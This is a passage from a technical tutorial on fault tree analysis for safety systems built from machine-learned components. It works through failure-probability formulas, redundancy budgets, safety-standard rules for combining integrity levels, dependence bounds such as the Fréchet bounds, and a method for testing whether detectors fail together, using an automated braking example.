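$$(C+P)(R+P) = CR + CP + PR + P = CR + P.$$

CP and PR drop out because P alone is enough to cause the failure. If the power supply fails on 0.00005 of demands, the pair's failure probability is about 0.0001 + 0.00005 = 0.00015. An engineer who skips the algebra and multiplies the probabilities of the gate's two inputs gets 0.01005², or about 0.0001, which leaves out almost all of the power supply's contribution. Analysts therefore reduce a tree to its minimal cut sets before they put in probabilities.

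### Combining the probabilities

The formulas below assume that components fail independently. For a series system whose components have failure probabilities $q_1, \ldots, q_n$, the system's failure probability is

$$Q = 1 - (1-q_1)(1-q_2)\cdots(1-q_n).$$

Saxena and Rao (2018), in *Degradation Analysis of Probabilistic Parallel Choice Systems*, note that a series system succeeds less often than its least reliable component. This is consistent with the minimum rule, by which a series system's threshold equals that of its weakest component, because the weakest component changes from one demand to the next. If two components each fail on 1% of demands, and mostly on different ones, the system fails on nearly 2%.

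A parallel system fails only when all its components do, so

$$Q = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n.$$

A k-out-of-n system fails when at least n−k+1 components fail. If they all have the same failure probability q,

$$Q = \sum_{j=n-k+1}^{n} \binom{n}{j} q^j (1-q)^{n-j}.$$

For two-out-of-three voting, the failure probability is $3q^2(1-q) + q^3$. With q = 0.01, this is 0.000298, about three times the 0.0001 for two components in parallel, because the vote fails if both components in any of the three possible pairs fail.

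A larger tree needs a formula that works for any arrangement. Engineers usually multiply the probabilities within each minimal cut set and add up the results:

$$Q \approx \sum_j \prod_{i \in K_j} q_i.$$

The rare-event approximation estimates the system's failure probability by multiplying the failure probabilities of the components in each cut set, then adding the products. The addition can't make the result too low, because it counts twice any demand on which two cut sets fail at once. But if the components in a cut set tend to fail on the same demands, their product is too small.

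NASA says the approximation is accurate to within 10% when the component probabilities are below 0.1, and tells users to choose a better method if the sum exceeds 0.1. The limit on the sum is the more reliable check. Twenty components in series with failure probabilities of 0.09 each satisfy the limit on component probabilities, but their sum is 1.8, and a probability can't exceed 1.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)*, give a slightly better formula, which treats the cut sets as if they were components in series:

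$$Q = 1 - \prod_j \Bigl(1 - \prod_{i \in K_j} q_i\Bigr).$$

It would be exact if the cut sets were independent, but they normally aren't, because the same component may belong to several. In two-out-of-three voting, each component belongs to two of the three cut sets.

At a failure probability of 1%, all of these methods give about 0.0003 for the vote. The choice of method matters more for learned components than for most hardware, because a detector can easily fail on 30% of demands in dense fog. With q = 0.3, the rare-event sum for the vote is 0.27, Lundteigen and Rausand's formula gives 0.246, and the exact answer is 0.216.

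Fault tree software can get the exact answer with a binary decision diagram, which splits the demands into groups that do not overlap. For a vote among A, B and C, the steps are as follows.

1. If A and B both fail, the system fails whatever C does. The probability is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.
2. If A fails and B works, the system fails only if C fails. The probability is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.063.
3. If A works, the system fails only if B and C both fail. The probability is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.063.

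Since no demand falls into two groups, the engineer can simply add them up to get 0.216.

### The braking system's failure probability

The probabilities in the braking example are small enough for the rare-event sum.

| Minimal cut set | Probability | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Camera detector and radar classifier | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 | 47% |
| Tracker | 0.0001 | 47% |
| Combiner | 0.00001 | 5% |
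| Brakes | 0.000001 | 0.5% |
| Total | 0.000211 | |

The system misses about one obstacle in 4,700. The exact formula gives 0.00021099, so the approximation error is negligible here. Wrongly assuming that the two channels fail independently could cause a much larger error. If both channels always missed the same obstacles, the pair's term would be 0.01 instead of 0.0001.

A third detector that also missed 1% of obstacles, independently of the other two, would reduce the detectors' term to 0.000001 but the total only to 0.000112. Even perfect detectors would leave a total of 0.000111, because the tracker, the combiner and the brakes are in series with them.

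The combiner's share is small in this design, but it sets a floor of 0.00001 on the system's failure probability, however many sensors are added. An engineer could duplicate the tracker, but the part that merges the two trackers' outputs would still be in series. This is a good reason to keep a combiner simple. Engineers can check every case if the combiner is a short piece of ordinary code that passes on any report it receives. Showing that a neural network trained to weigh the camera against the radar fails on fewer than 0.00001 of demands would take about 300,000 demands without a failure.

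*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found a similar floor in a model of a self-driving car. When perception had detected a hazard correctly and in time, the driving policy, which decides how to drive, failed at a rate of between 0.000001 and 0.00001. This rate dominated the car's safety, and varying the other parameters made almost no difference. The policy's failure rate was much higher after a perception failure, at 0.001 in some experiments, but perception failures were rare. With these figures, perception would have to fail on roughly one hazard in a thousand to contribute as much to the overall failure rate as the lower policy rate does, and on one in a hundred to match the higher one.

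### When two sensors are not a redundant pair

The AND gate is right only if either channel can do the whole job by itself. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* criticizes the common practice of feeding camera, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) into a single sensing channel. The sensors' fields of view overlap, but the channel needs all of them, so mud on the camera lens can disable it. In a fault tree, such a channel is one component. The paper recommends separate channels, such as one for the camera and another for radar and lidar, each able to operate the car safely without the other.

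Separate channels may still cover different obstacles. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) argues that engineers should judge redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers, because the number of sensors is a poor guide to either. It cites Cassel and colleagues (2020), who describe sensors that each provide only part of the information a car needs, and Ye and Wang (2022), who use the shape of a motorway entrance to derive the ranges and angles a car must be able to sense. A car may therefore have enough sensors overall but too few on one side.

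Suppose the radar covers only the road straight ahead, and 5% of obstacles approach from the side. The radar's miss rate of 1% applies to obstacles ahead, and the camera is alone for the rest. The pair's term becomes

$$0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.000595,$$

which is almost six times the original figure. Over four fifths of these misses come from the 5% of obstacles that approach from the side. An engineer can avoid the mistake by drawing a separate tree for each type of demand and weighting the results by the operational profile.

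### From a target to budgets

To run the calculation backward, the engineer needs a target. *MTBF Model for AVs* offers one route.

This 2022 paper starts from a goal for the whole vehicle of an average of a million hours between failures. Using data from ordinary traffic on German motorways, it calculates that the perception error rate must stay below 0.00001 to meet that goal. The calculation allows for errors that cause no vehicle failure because another component or the traffic situation masks them.

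*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) starts instead from the rate at which human drivers have fatal accidents. It divides this rate by a safety factor of 10 to 100 and allocates between a tenth and a half of the result to perception. This budget allows perception to cause fatal accidents at 1/1,000 to 1/20 of the human rate. The paper calls both factors ad hoc assumptions, so the fifty-fold range comes more from judgement than from data.

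Targets like these are per hour or per kilometre, while a learned component has a failure probability per demand. Converting one to the other requires knowing how often demands occur. Delseny and colleagues assume one obstacle a minute in the city and one an hour in the countryside. At these rates, the braking system would miss an obstacle about every 79 hours in the city and every 4,700 hours in the countryside. Many of these misses would be harmless in a car with an attentive driver. To include the driver's braking in the analysis, an engineer has to add "the driver does not brake either" to the tree under an AND gate, with its own probability.

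Suppose the target failure probability for the braking system is 0.0001 per demand, a little under half its present value. The budgets of the cut sets must add up to no more than this. The brakes and the combiner already perform well, so the engineer leaves them as they are, which uses up 0.000011. Of the remaining 0.000089, the tracker gets 0.00004 and the detectors get 0.000049. Since the detectors' term is the product of their miss rates, each may miss $\sqrt{0.000049}$, or 0.7%, of obstacles.

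| Component | Failure probability now | Budget | Demands without a failure to show it at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera detector | 0.01 | 0.007 | about 430 |
| Radar classifier | 0.01 | 0.007 | about 430 |
| Tracker | 0.0001 | 0.00004 | about 75,000 |
| Combiner | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | about 300,000 |
| Brakes | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | about 3 million |

Many other divisions would meet the target, and the best one depends on what each improvement costs. An equal split would give each cut set 0.000025. The tracker would then have to become four times better, while the brakes could become 25 times worse than they are now, with no benefit.

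Good service records for the same brakes can replace a test of three million demands. NASA ranks such records as the best source of failure data and standard handbooks as the worst. A newly trained model has neither, so its failure budget depends on tests.

Testing the two detectors separately takes only 430 demands each, but it verifies their joint budget of 0.000049 only if they fail independently, because separate tests don't measure how often both miss the same obstacle. Testing the pair together doesn't require that assumption, but it takes about 61,000 demands, and at least one detector must find the obstacle on every demand.

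Testing each component at 95% confidence does not give 95% confidence in the system either. With five components, the chance that at least one passes despite exceeding its budget may be as high as 25%. Testing each at 99% lowers this to at most 5%, but requires about 50% more demands.

### A second tree for false alarms

So far we have considered only missed obstacles, but the car can also brake hard when nothing is there, and a following car may hit it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) lists missed objects and "ghost" objects as separate types of sensing error, along with wrong measurements and errors of meaning, such as misreading the colour of a traffic light. Delseny and colleagues rate a missed pedestrian as catastrophic and a false detection as only major, so the two failures also need different targets.

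A false alarm needs its own tree because the two detectors are in parallel for misses but in series for false alarms, which puts them under an OR gate. The demand also changes to a stretch of driving with nothing to brake for, such as one minute of clear road.

Suppose each detector reports a ghost in 0.1% of such minutes, and all detectors fail independently. The table compares three rules for the combiner. The last rule needs a third detector, which is as good as the other two.

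| The combiner passes on an obstacle if | Obstacles missed | Clear minutes with a ghost |
|---|---|---|
| either of two detectors reports it | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| both of two detectors report it | 0.0199 | 0.000001 |
| at least two of three detectors report it | 0.0003 | 0.000003 |

With two detectors, an engineer has to choose between guarding against missed detections and guarding against false alarms. Two-out-of-three voting guards well against both, so a third detector is worth adding if false alarms matter.

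The fault tree for misses also gives the cut sets for false alarms. Nicoletti and colleagues define a minimal path set as a smallest set of components that keeps the system working as long as they all work. If reports from certain detectors are enough to make the car brake for a real obstacle, false reports from the same detectors are enough to make it brake when there is no obstacle. The detectors' minimal path sets for misses are therefore their minimal cut sets for false alarms. Under the either-detector rule, these sets are the camera alone and the radar alone.

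The tracker's position in the tree also changes. For misses it was in series with the detectors, but a ghost causes braking only if a detector reports it *and* the tracker accepts it. If the tracker discards 95% of ghosts because they vanish after a frame or two, a ghost reaches the brakes in 0.0001 of clear minutes under the either-detector rule, or about once in 167 hours of driving on clear roads. The combiner and the brakes can also trigger by themselves, so they stay under an OR gate.

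Hardware engineers have long dealt with the same reversal. NASA gives the example of two amplifiers in parallel, each with a failure probability of 0.001. If one fails "open", the other keeps working, but if either fails "short", the system fails. Nine tenths of the failures are open, and the analysis treats the rest as critical, so the probability that a single failure brings down the system is 0.0002. The probability that both amplifiers fail open is less than 0.000001 if they fail independently. A third amplifier would make the system more likely to fail, because it could also fail short. The engineers who analysed the Minuteman missile likewise drew three trees, for inadvertent programmed launch, accidental motor ignition and fault launch.

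The two trees share their components, so an engineer can't set the budgets separately. A detector reports an object when its confidence score exceeds a cutoff. Suppose lowering the camera's cutoff halves its misses to 0.5% but triples its ghosts to 0.3%. The pair's term for misses falls from 0.0001 to 0.00005, while the ghosts that get past the combiner double from 0.002 to 0.004. The engineer has to find a cutoff that meets both targets, or change the design if none exists.

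### A fault tree from medicine

*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) presents a fault tree for a hospital process in which a machine-learning model marks organs or possible tumours in a scan and physicians use its output to decide on treatment. The top event is that the patient gets the wrong treatment, either because the prescription was wrong or because staff administered it wrongly. On the model's branch, a faulty output comes from a problem with the input or with the model itself. An AND gate joins this faulty output with the physicians' failure to notice the error.

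Mercolli and colleagues consider this AND gate the most important part of the tree. They argue that a hospital could in principle use even an unreliable model safely by concentrating all its checks on the physicians' decision. But they caution that only a single step would then keep the model's error from reaching the patient.

The tree drawn by Mercolli and colleagues has no probabilities, so it can't show whether that one step is enough. They score the risks in a separate table, multiplying ratings from 1 to 10 for how often a failure occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect. A model that lacks robustness scores highest, at 3 × 8 × 10 = 240. They say these ratings are only illustrative, and they question whether multiplying them is meaningful. The product is not a probability, so an engineer can't use it in a fault tree.

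The tree also doesn't show how the two events under the AND gate depend on each other. Their joint probability is the model's error rate multiplied by the chance that physicians overlook an error *given that the model has made one*. Suppose the model misses a tumour in 1% of patients, and physicians working alone overlook 5% of tumours. Multiplying the two gives 0.05%. But if the model misses mostly faint tumours, and physicians overlook half of the tumours it misses, the result is 0.5%, ten times as high.

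Mercolli and colleagues cut some branches short to keep the example simple, including those that lead to faulty scans. The top event also combines two failures that would be better analysed separately. Missing a tumour leads to too little treatment, while marking one that isn't there leads to too much. Physicians may also be much better at rejecting a false mark than at finding an unmarked tumour.

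### How safety standards combine ratings

Engineers often cannot measure how likely a design mistake is, so safety standards also rate components by how rigorously their developers worked, and have rules for combining the ratings. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. Part 2 of its 2010 edition contains the rules for combining them.

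For hardware, clause 7.4.4 assigns elements in series the lowest level among them. It assigns redundant channels the highest level of any channel, plus one level for each hardware fault the group can tolerate. Two SIL 2 channels can therefore support SIL 3 if either is enough on its own.

Clause 7.4.3 covers design mistakes, which matter more for a learned component with fixed parameters. Two elements at the same level can together count as one level higher if a failure requires a mistake in both. The developer must justify that they are sufficiently independent, and can't gain further levels by adding more elements of the same kind. This is stricter than multiplying probabilities. For a safety function that rarely has to act, each level covers a factor of ten, and a failure probability of 0.005 falls within SIL 2. Multiplying the probabilities for two such elements gives 0.000025, which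 falls within SIL 4, but the clause allows only SIL 3.

ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, works from the top down. It rates requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. Clause 5 of part 9 (2018 edition) lets developers split a requirement between redundant elements. An ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements, or one ASIL C and one ASIL A. Each element must meet the original requirement by itself, and an analysis of dependent failures must show that the elements are sufficiently independent. Two copies of the same software are not normally independent enough. The split does not change the targets for random hardware failures.

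In the braking system, the camera and radar channels could split an ASIL D requirement to detect obstacles, with each channel meeting ASIL B. The combiner would still have to meet ASIL D, because both channels depend on it.

Independence is the difficult condition to meet for learned components. Delseny and colleagues suggest making redundant components dissimilar by using different training data, types of model, software frameworks, sensors or processors, but they consider estimating how far this prevents common-cause failures an open problem. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024 for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, supplements ISO 26262, so developers who split a requirement between two learned components still have to show that the components are independent.

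Aviation rules also allow independent items to share a requirement at a lower assurance level. The first machine-learning guidance from the European regulator EASA, published in 2021, allowed no such reduction for items within an AI-based subsystem until there was more experience with the technology. EASA has since revised its guidance, so an applicant should check the current version before relying on redundancy to lower an assurance level.

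## What dependence does to the combined limit

Fault tree calculations usually assume that components fail independently. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) calls this assumption standard, on the grounds that the gates capture all dependencies. They can capture dependence on a shared power supply, which can be added to the tree as a component. But two detectors trained on the same images have no such shared component to add, so the engineer needs to know how far the system's limit could move if the detectors do not fail independently.

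### Thresholds that vary together

Suppose detectors A and B each have a failure threshold of 10 on half of all demands and 30 on the rest. Each has a mean threshold of 20, but if A's threshold is 10 exactly when B's is 30, a series system of the two fails at 10 on every demand and a parallel system fails at 30. These results change if the detectors have their low thresholds on the same demands, or if their thresholds vary independently.

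| How the two thresholds vary | Mean threshold in series | Mean threshold in parallel | Series failures at noise 20 | Parallel failures at noise 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One is low when the other is high | 10 | 30 | 100% | 0% |
| Independently | 15 | 25 | 75% | 25% |
| Both are low on the same demands | 20 | 20 | 50% | 50% |

Tests of A alone and B alone give identical results in all three cases. The series and parallel means always add up to 40, because on each demand the smaller and larger thresholds are A's and B's in some order. Any dependence that raises the series mean therefore lowers the parallel mean by the same amount.

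The minimum and maximum rules apply to single demands, not to averages, so an engineer should combine the components' results on each demand before summarizing them. Moustapha and colleagues do this for structures by combining the components' margins for each input and then calculating how often the result is a failure. For the detectors, an engineer would run A and B on the same frames, work out the system's threshold on each frame, and read the limit off those thresholds. This calculation needs no assumption about dependence because the data already reflect how A and B depend on each other.

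An engineer cannot measure how the components' failures depend on each other if the suppliers tested them on different frames, or if each supplier gives only a limit. The engineer can still calculate how wrong the combined limit could be.

### Combining stated limits

Suppose each of n components has a stress limit at which it fails with probability α. In a series system, the minimum rule sets the system's limit to the smallest of these. At that stress, the component with the smallest limit fails with probability α, so the system fails with at least that probability. Every other component is at or below its own limit, so it fails with probability at most α. The system's failure probability therefore can't exceed nα, even if no two components ever fail on the same demand.

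With α at 1%, a series system of two components therefore fails on between 1% and 2% of demands when the stress equals the smallest component limit, and a system of twenty fails on between 1% and 20%. If the twenty components are independent and have equal limits, the system fails on $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or 18.2%, of demands. An engineer who calls this stress "the system's limit at 1%" may understate the failure rate by a factor of almost twenty, even though every supplier's figure is correct.

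The maximum rule is safe for a parallel group. At the largest limit, the group fails only if the component with that limit fails, so the group's failure probability is at most α, and it may be far lower if the components fail independently.

If each of the n components in a series system is limited to the stress at which it fails with probability α/n, the system fails with probability at most α, however the failures depend on one another. This is because the system's failure probability can't exceed the sum of the components' failure probabilities. For twenty components and a system limit of 1%, each component's limit is the stress at which it fails on 0.05% of demands. These limits are barely stricter than necessary if the components fail independently, since the system then fails on 0.995% of demands. If the components always fail together, the system fails on only 0.05% of demands, and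 the limits could have been higher.

Suppose every detector fails on 0.05% of frames at noise 6, on 1% at noise 10 and on 10% at noise 14. Twenty detectors in series have a 1% limit of about noise 6 if they fail independently and noise 10 if they always fail together. Two detectors in parallel have a 1% limit of noise 14 if they fail independently, because 10% of 10% is 1%, and noise 10 if they always fail together.

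The stricter component limits take much more data to verify. At 95% confidence, showing that a detector fails on less than 0.05% of frames takes about 6,000 frames without a failure, compared with 300 for 1%. If all twenty components can run together, testing the whole series at the intended stress takes only 300 frames without a system failure. Dividing α is most useful when different suppliers have to state their limits before anyone has assembled the system.

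By similar reasoning, the combined limit for a k-out-of-n voting system is the (n−k+1)th smallest component limit. The system fails at that stress only if at least n−k+1 components fail. Only n−k components come earlier in the order, so at least one of the other k must have failed at or below its own limit, which happens with probability at most kα. For two-out-of-three voting the bound is 2α, and it can be reached. If A always fails at the chosen stress, and B and C each fail on 1% of demands but never on the same ones, the vote fails on 2%. Setting the component limits at α/k therefore keeps the system's failure probability at or below α.

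### The Fréchet bounds

The same kind of argument gives bounds at any stress. If component i fails with probability $p_i$ at that stress, then

$$\max_i p_i \;\le\; P_{\text{series}} \;\le\; \min\Bigl(1, \sum_i p_i\Bigr),$$

$$\max\Bigl(0, \sum_i p_i - (n-1)\Bigr) \;\le\; P_{\text{parallel}} \;\le\; \min_i p_i.$$

These are the Fréchet bounds. Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that no one can tighten them without information about the dependence, according to *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004).

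A series system fails at least as often as its worst component, and it fails most often when no two component failures coincide. A parallel system can't fail more often than its best component. The lower bound on its failure probability is positive only when component failures are so common that they must overlap. If two detectors fail on 60% and 70% of demands in very dense fog, they must fail together on at least 30%.

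If two components each fail on 1% of demands, a series system built from them fails on between 1% and 2% of demands, and a parallel system on between 0% and 1%. Assuming independence gives 1.99% for the series system, which is almost the worst case, and 0.01% for the parallel system, which is almost the best case. A mistaken assumption of independence therefore matters far less in the series calculation than in the parallel one.

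Under perfect positive dependence, whenever a more reliable component fails, every less reliable one fails too. The failure probability of a series system is then the largest of the component probabilities, and that of a parallel system is the smallest. If the dependence is perfect at every stress, the minimum and maximum rules are also exact for stated limits, so the series limit is the smallest component limit and the parallel limit is the largest. The order is reversed for limits because the component with the lowest threshold has the highest failure probability. Under this dependence, redundancy adds no benefit, because a parallel group is no better than its best member.

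Ferson and colleagues suggest that components from the same vendor, or with the same inspection and repair history, may be closer to perfect dependence than to independence. Two detectors built on the same pretrained network similarly share a history.

Partial knowledge of how components depend on each other may not lower the upper bound on a series system's failure probability by much. In *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020) show that if every pair of components is independent, but three or more may still be dependent, the upper bound is at most a quarter lower than the Fréchet bound. For twenty components that each fail on 1% of demands, their formula lowers the bound only from 20% to 19.8%.

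### Positively associated components

Engineers often have reason to believe that components tend to fail on the same demands, even if they can't say how strongly. Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, worked out what follows from this. They call random quantities $T_1, \ldots, T_n$ associated if

$$\operatorname{Cov}[F(T_1, \ldots, T_n),\, G(T_1, \ldots, T_n)] \ge 0$$

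for every pair of functions F and G that never decrease when one of the quantities increases. If the quantities are thresholds, any two measures of performance that can only benefit from higher thresholds must have a covariance of zero or more.

Two proven properties make the definition usable without checking every pair of functions. Independent quantities are associated, and non-decreasing functions of associated quantities are also associated. Suppose each detector's threshold is the sum of how easy the scene is, $E$, and a term specific to that detector, $U_i$, where $E$ and all the $U_i$ are independent. The thresholds $E + U_i$ are non-decreasing functions of independent quantities, so they are associated. The same is true of the components' states $X_i$ (1 for working, 0 for failed).

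Now let F be the first component's state and G the product of the others. The definition gives

$$\mathbb{E}[X_1 X_2 \cdots X_n] \ge \mathbb{E}[X_1]\,\mathbb{E}[X_2 \cdots X_n],$$

and repeating the step shows that the probability that all components work is at least the product of their separate probabilities of working. The probability that all fail is likewise at least the product of their failure probabilities. Assuming independence is therefore cautious for a series system of associated components, because it makes the system look worse than it is. For a parallel system it is incautious.

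Component failures can be associated solely because the components share a stress. *Time-varying reliability models for parallel systems consisting of beam structures* (Gao and Xie, 2024) notes that beams sharing one load do not fail independently, because a heavy load strains all of them at once. Fog affects detectors in the same way. Suppose 10% of demands come in fog, where each detector fails on 10% of demands independently of the others, and no detector fails in clear air. Each detector then fails on 1% of all demands.

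| System | Failure probability assuming independence | True failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Two in series | 1.99% | 1.9% |
| Twenty in series | 18.2% | 8.8% |
| Two in parallel | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Three in parallel | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

For parallel systems, the error grows with each added detector, from a factor of ten with two detectors to a factor of a hundred with three.

Positive association is still an assumption, and some components are likely to violate it. An ordinary camera works worst at night, while a thermal camera works worst on hot days, when the road is as warm as a pedestrian. Joag-Dev and Proschan, in *Negative Association of Random Variables with Applications*, study the opposite kind of dependence, for which both product inequalities reverse. Assuming independence then underestimates the failure probability of a series system, though the error is small when failures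 are rare. If the two cameras each fail on 1% of demands and never on the same ones, the series system fails on 2% of demands, compared with 1.99% under independence.

### Voting and mixed systems

Most real systems mix series and parallel parts, and for these, positive association alone doesn't determine the direction of the error. Suppose a system needs at least one of two detectors and at least one of two trackers to work, and either tracker can use either detector's output. In dense fog, each of the four components fails on 10% of demands.

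| Which components always fail together | System failure probability |
|---|---|
| None, because all four are independent | 1.99% |
| The two detectors, and separately the two trackers | 19% |
| Detector 1 with tracker 1, and separately detector 2 with tracker 2 | 1% |
| All four | 10% |

The components are positively associated in every row. Dependence between components that back each other up, such as two detectors trained on the same images, makes the system almost ten times as likely to fail as it would be if the components were independent. Dependence between a detector and the tracker on the same computer halves the failure probability, because their failures coincide more often and either failure alone would already disable the channel.

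In two-out-of-three voting, whether dependence raises or lowers the failure rate also depends on the stress. At a stress where each detector fails on 1% of demands, the vote fails on about 0.03% if the detectors are independent and on 1% if they always fail together. At a stress where each fails on 60%, the vote fails on 64.8% if they are independent and on 60% if they always fail together, so dependence lowers the failure rate.

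A majority vote can fail more often under partial dependence than under perfect dependence. *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (Gasparin and Ramdas, 2024) discusses votes among statistical estimates that may depend on one another in any way, and its argument applies equally to detectors. If three detectors each fail on 1% of demands, there are on average three component failures per hundred demands. Each failure of the vote requires at least two component failures, so the vote fails on at most 1.5% of demands, compared with 1% if the detectors always fail together. The vote reaches the 1.5% limit if each of the three pairs of detectors fails together on a different 0.5% of demands.

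In this worst case, each pair of detectors fails together fifty times as often as it would under independence, but all three detectors never fail at once. The three are therefore not positively associated, although every pair is. Esary and colleagues prove that two components that can only work or fail are associated if their covariance is zero or more, but checking each pair this way is not enough to show that three or more components are associated.

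Testing pairs of components can still bound this system's failure rate, because a two-out-of-three vote can't fail unless both components in some pair fail. If tests showed that every pair was independent, both components in a given pair would fail on 0.01% of demands. The vote would then fail on at most 3 × 0.01%, or 0.03%, of demands, even if the three components together were not independent.

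More generally, an engineer who knows how often all the components in each minimal cut set fail together can add up these probabilities to get a safe upper bound for any coherent system. For associated components, Esary and colleagues prove a slightly lower bound. It is Lundteigen and Rausand's formula with the true joint probabilities in place of the products:

$$P_{\text{system}} \le 1 - \prod_j \bigl(1 - \Pr(\text{all of } K_j \text{ fail})\bigr).$$

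If the three voting detectors fail only together, on 1% of demands, the bound by Esary and colleagues gives 2.97%, compared with 3% from adding the cut-set probabilities and a true value of 1%. Esary and colleagues warn that their bound is a poor approximation for a two-out-of-three system whose components can fail simultaneously. At small probabilities, the bound is only slightly tighter than the sum, so it is rarely worth arguing over whether the components are associated. It is much more important to find out how often all the components in each cut set fail together.

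### Passing intervals through a fault tree

When the joint probabilities are unknown, an engineer can use the Fréchet bounds to calculate an interval at each gate instead of a single number. If the inputs are also intervals, the engineer calculates the lower end of the result from the inputs' lower ends and the upper end from their upper ends.

Ferson and colleagues demonstrate the method on a tank that a pump fills with compressed air, an example from the NRC's 1981 handbook. The tank ruptures if it is defective, if the pump's relay sticks, or if both the pressure switch and the emergency shutdown fail. The shutdown fails if an on-switch, a second relay or a timer fails. Per million demands, the tank fails 5 times, the two relays and the on-switch 30 times each, and the pressure switch and the timer 100 times each. With no assumption about dependence, the calculation up the fault tree is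 as follows, again per million demands.

1. The second relay or the timer fails between 100 and 130 times.
2. With the on-switch added, the shutdown fails between 100 and 160 times.
3. The pressure switch and the shutdown both fail between 0 and 100 times.
4. With the pump's relay added, the total is between 30 and 130.
5. With the tank added, the total is between 30 and 135.

Assuming independence gives 35, but the interval extends to 135, so the true failure probability could be almost four times higher. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the AND gate in step 3. When Ferson and colleagues made more assumptions at the other gates but none at this one, the interval was still 35 to 135. When they assumed a correlation of 0.15 at the AND gate, the interval shrank to between 34.99 and 35.04.

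That last result looks more reassuring than it should. Their 0.15 is a parameter of a formula, the Frank copula, in which such a value has almost no effect on rare events. Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, use the ordinary correlation coefficient ρ instead. For events with probabilities a and b, it gives

$$\Pr(\text{both}) = ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}.$$

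With ρ = 0.15 at the AND gate, the upper end of the tank's interval rises from 35 to about 52. An engineer who takes a correlation from one source and a formula from another has to check that "correlation" means the same thing in both.

Under this formula, even a small correlation matters when failures are rare. If the camera and the radar each miss 1% of obstacles, a correlation of 0.1 raises their joint miss probability from 0.0001 to 0.0011. The correlation can't fall below about −0.01, because the joint probability would then be negative. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues' method returns the nearest Fréchet bound when someone enters an impossible correlation. It also accepts a range for ρ, so an engineer who can justify a correlation between 0 and 0.1 gets a joint probability between 0.0001 and 0.0011.

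For the braking system from the previous section, the Fréchet bounds put the pair's joint miss probability between 0 and 0.01. Adding the tracker, the combiner and the brakes gives a system failure probability between 0.0001 and 0.0101, compared with 0.000211 under independence. Knowing that the dependence is positive would not lower the upper bound noticeably, because perfect positive dependence gives the pair a joint miss probability of 0.01.

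Ferson and colleagues argue that analysts should assume nothing about dependence by default, and that anyone who wants a narrower answer should justify it with evidence. Without an assumption, the interval is too wide to show whether the system meets a target of, say, 0.001, but the single figure of 0.000211 can't show that either if nobody has checked the assumption behind it.

Some of the width may come from the calculation itself. When a component appears in several places, working gate by gate treats each appearance as if it could behave differently, so the result is safe but can be too pessimistic. For two-out-of-three voting with component failure probabilities of 1%, each pair's AND gate gives 0% to 1%, and the OR gate above them gives 0% to 3%, although the true maximum is 1.5%.

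Linear programming finds the exact maximum of the system's failure probability. Ramachandra and Natarajan describe a version due to Theodore Hailperin, in which the unknowns are the probabilities of every pattern of working and failed components. Three detectors have eight patterns, whose probabilities must add up to 1. The probabilities of the patterns in which A fails must add up to A's failure probability, and the same holds for B and C. The program then finds the largest total probability for the patterns in which the system fails. Any measured joint failure probability can be added as another constraint.

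The number of patterns doubles with every component, so twenty components have over a million. Ferson and colleagues note that finding the best possible bounds is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as systems grow. For large systems, *Improved Bounds on the Probability of a Union* (Adler and Karp, 2025) gives formulas that use the joint probabilities of small groups of components to bound the probability of at least r failures.

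A few joint measurements can narrow an interval more than any of these refinements. If the camera and radar are tested on the same 6,000 obstacles and never both miss the same one, their joint miss probability is below about 0.0005 at 95% confidence. The upper end of the braking system's interval then falls from 0.0101 to about 0.0006.

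## Testing whether learned components fail together

To find out how often two components fail together, an engineer has to run both on the same demands. The procedure has four steps.

1. Fix the version of each component, and use one definition of failure for all of them.
2. Draw demands from the operational profile and run every component on each one. Sensors have to record the same moment.
3. Make a table with a row for each demand and a column for each component, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Keep the wrong outputs too, because one of the measures below needs them.
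4. For each minimal cut set, count the demands on which all its components failed, and compare the count with the number that independence predicts.

Suppose an engineer tests the camera detector and the radar classifier on 10,000 obstacles, with these results:

| | Radar finds it | Radar misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera finds it | 9,812 | 88 | 9,900 |
| Camera misses it | 88 | 12 | 100 |
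| Total | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |

If the two failed independently, they would both miss about 100 × 100 / 10,000 = 1 obstacle. They both missed 12, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion such tests. The pair's failure probability is therefore about 0.0012, not the 0.0001 that independence would give, and at 95% confidence it is below 0.0019. The fault tree needs this joint probability. The measures below can help compare or explain joint failures, but they can't replace the count of obstacles that both components missed.

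The correct answers must come from a source that does not make the same mistakes as the components. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one language model's answers to grade other models. Each grader overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was strongest for models from the grader's own company or family. A test that relies on such a grader will miss the joint failures it is meant to detect.

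### What the measures show and what they miss

The correlation between two columns of the table is

$$\rho = \frac{N n_{12} - n_1 n_2}{\sqrt{n_1(N-n_1)\,n_2(N-n_2)}},$$

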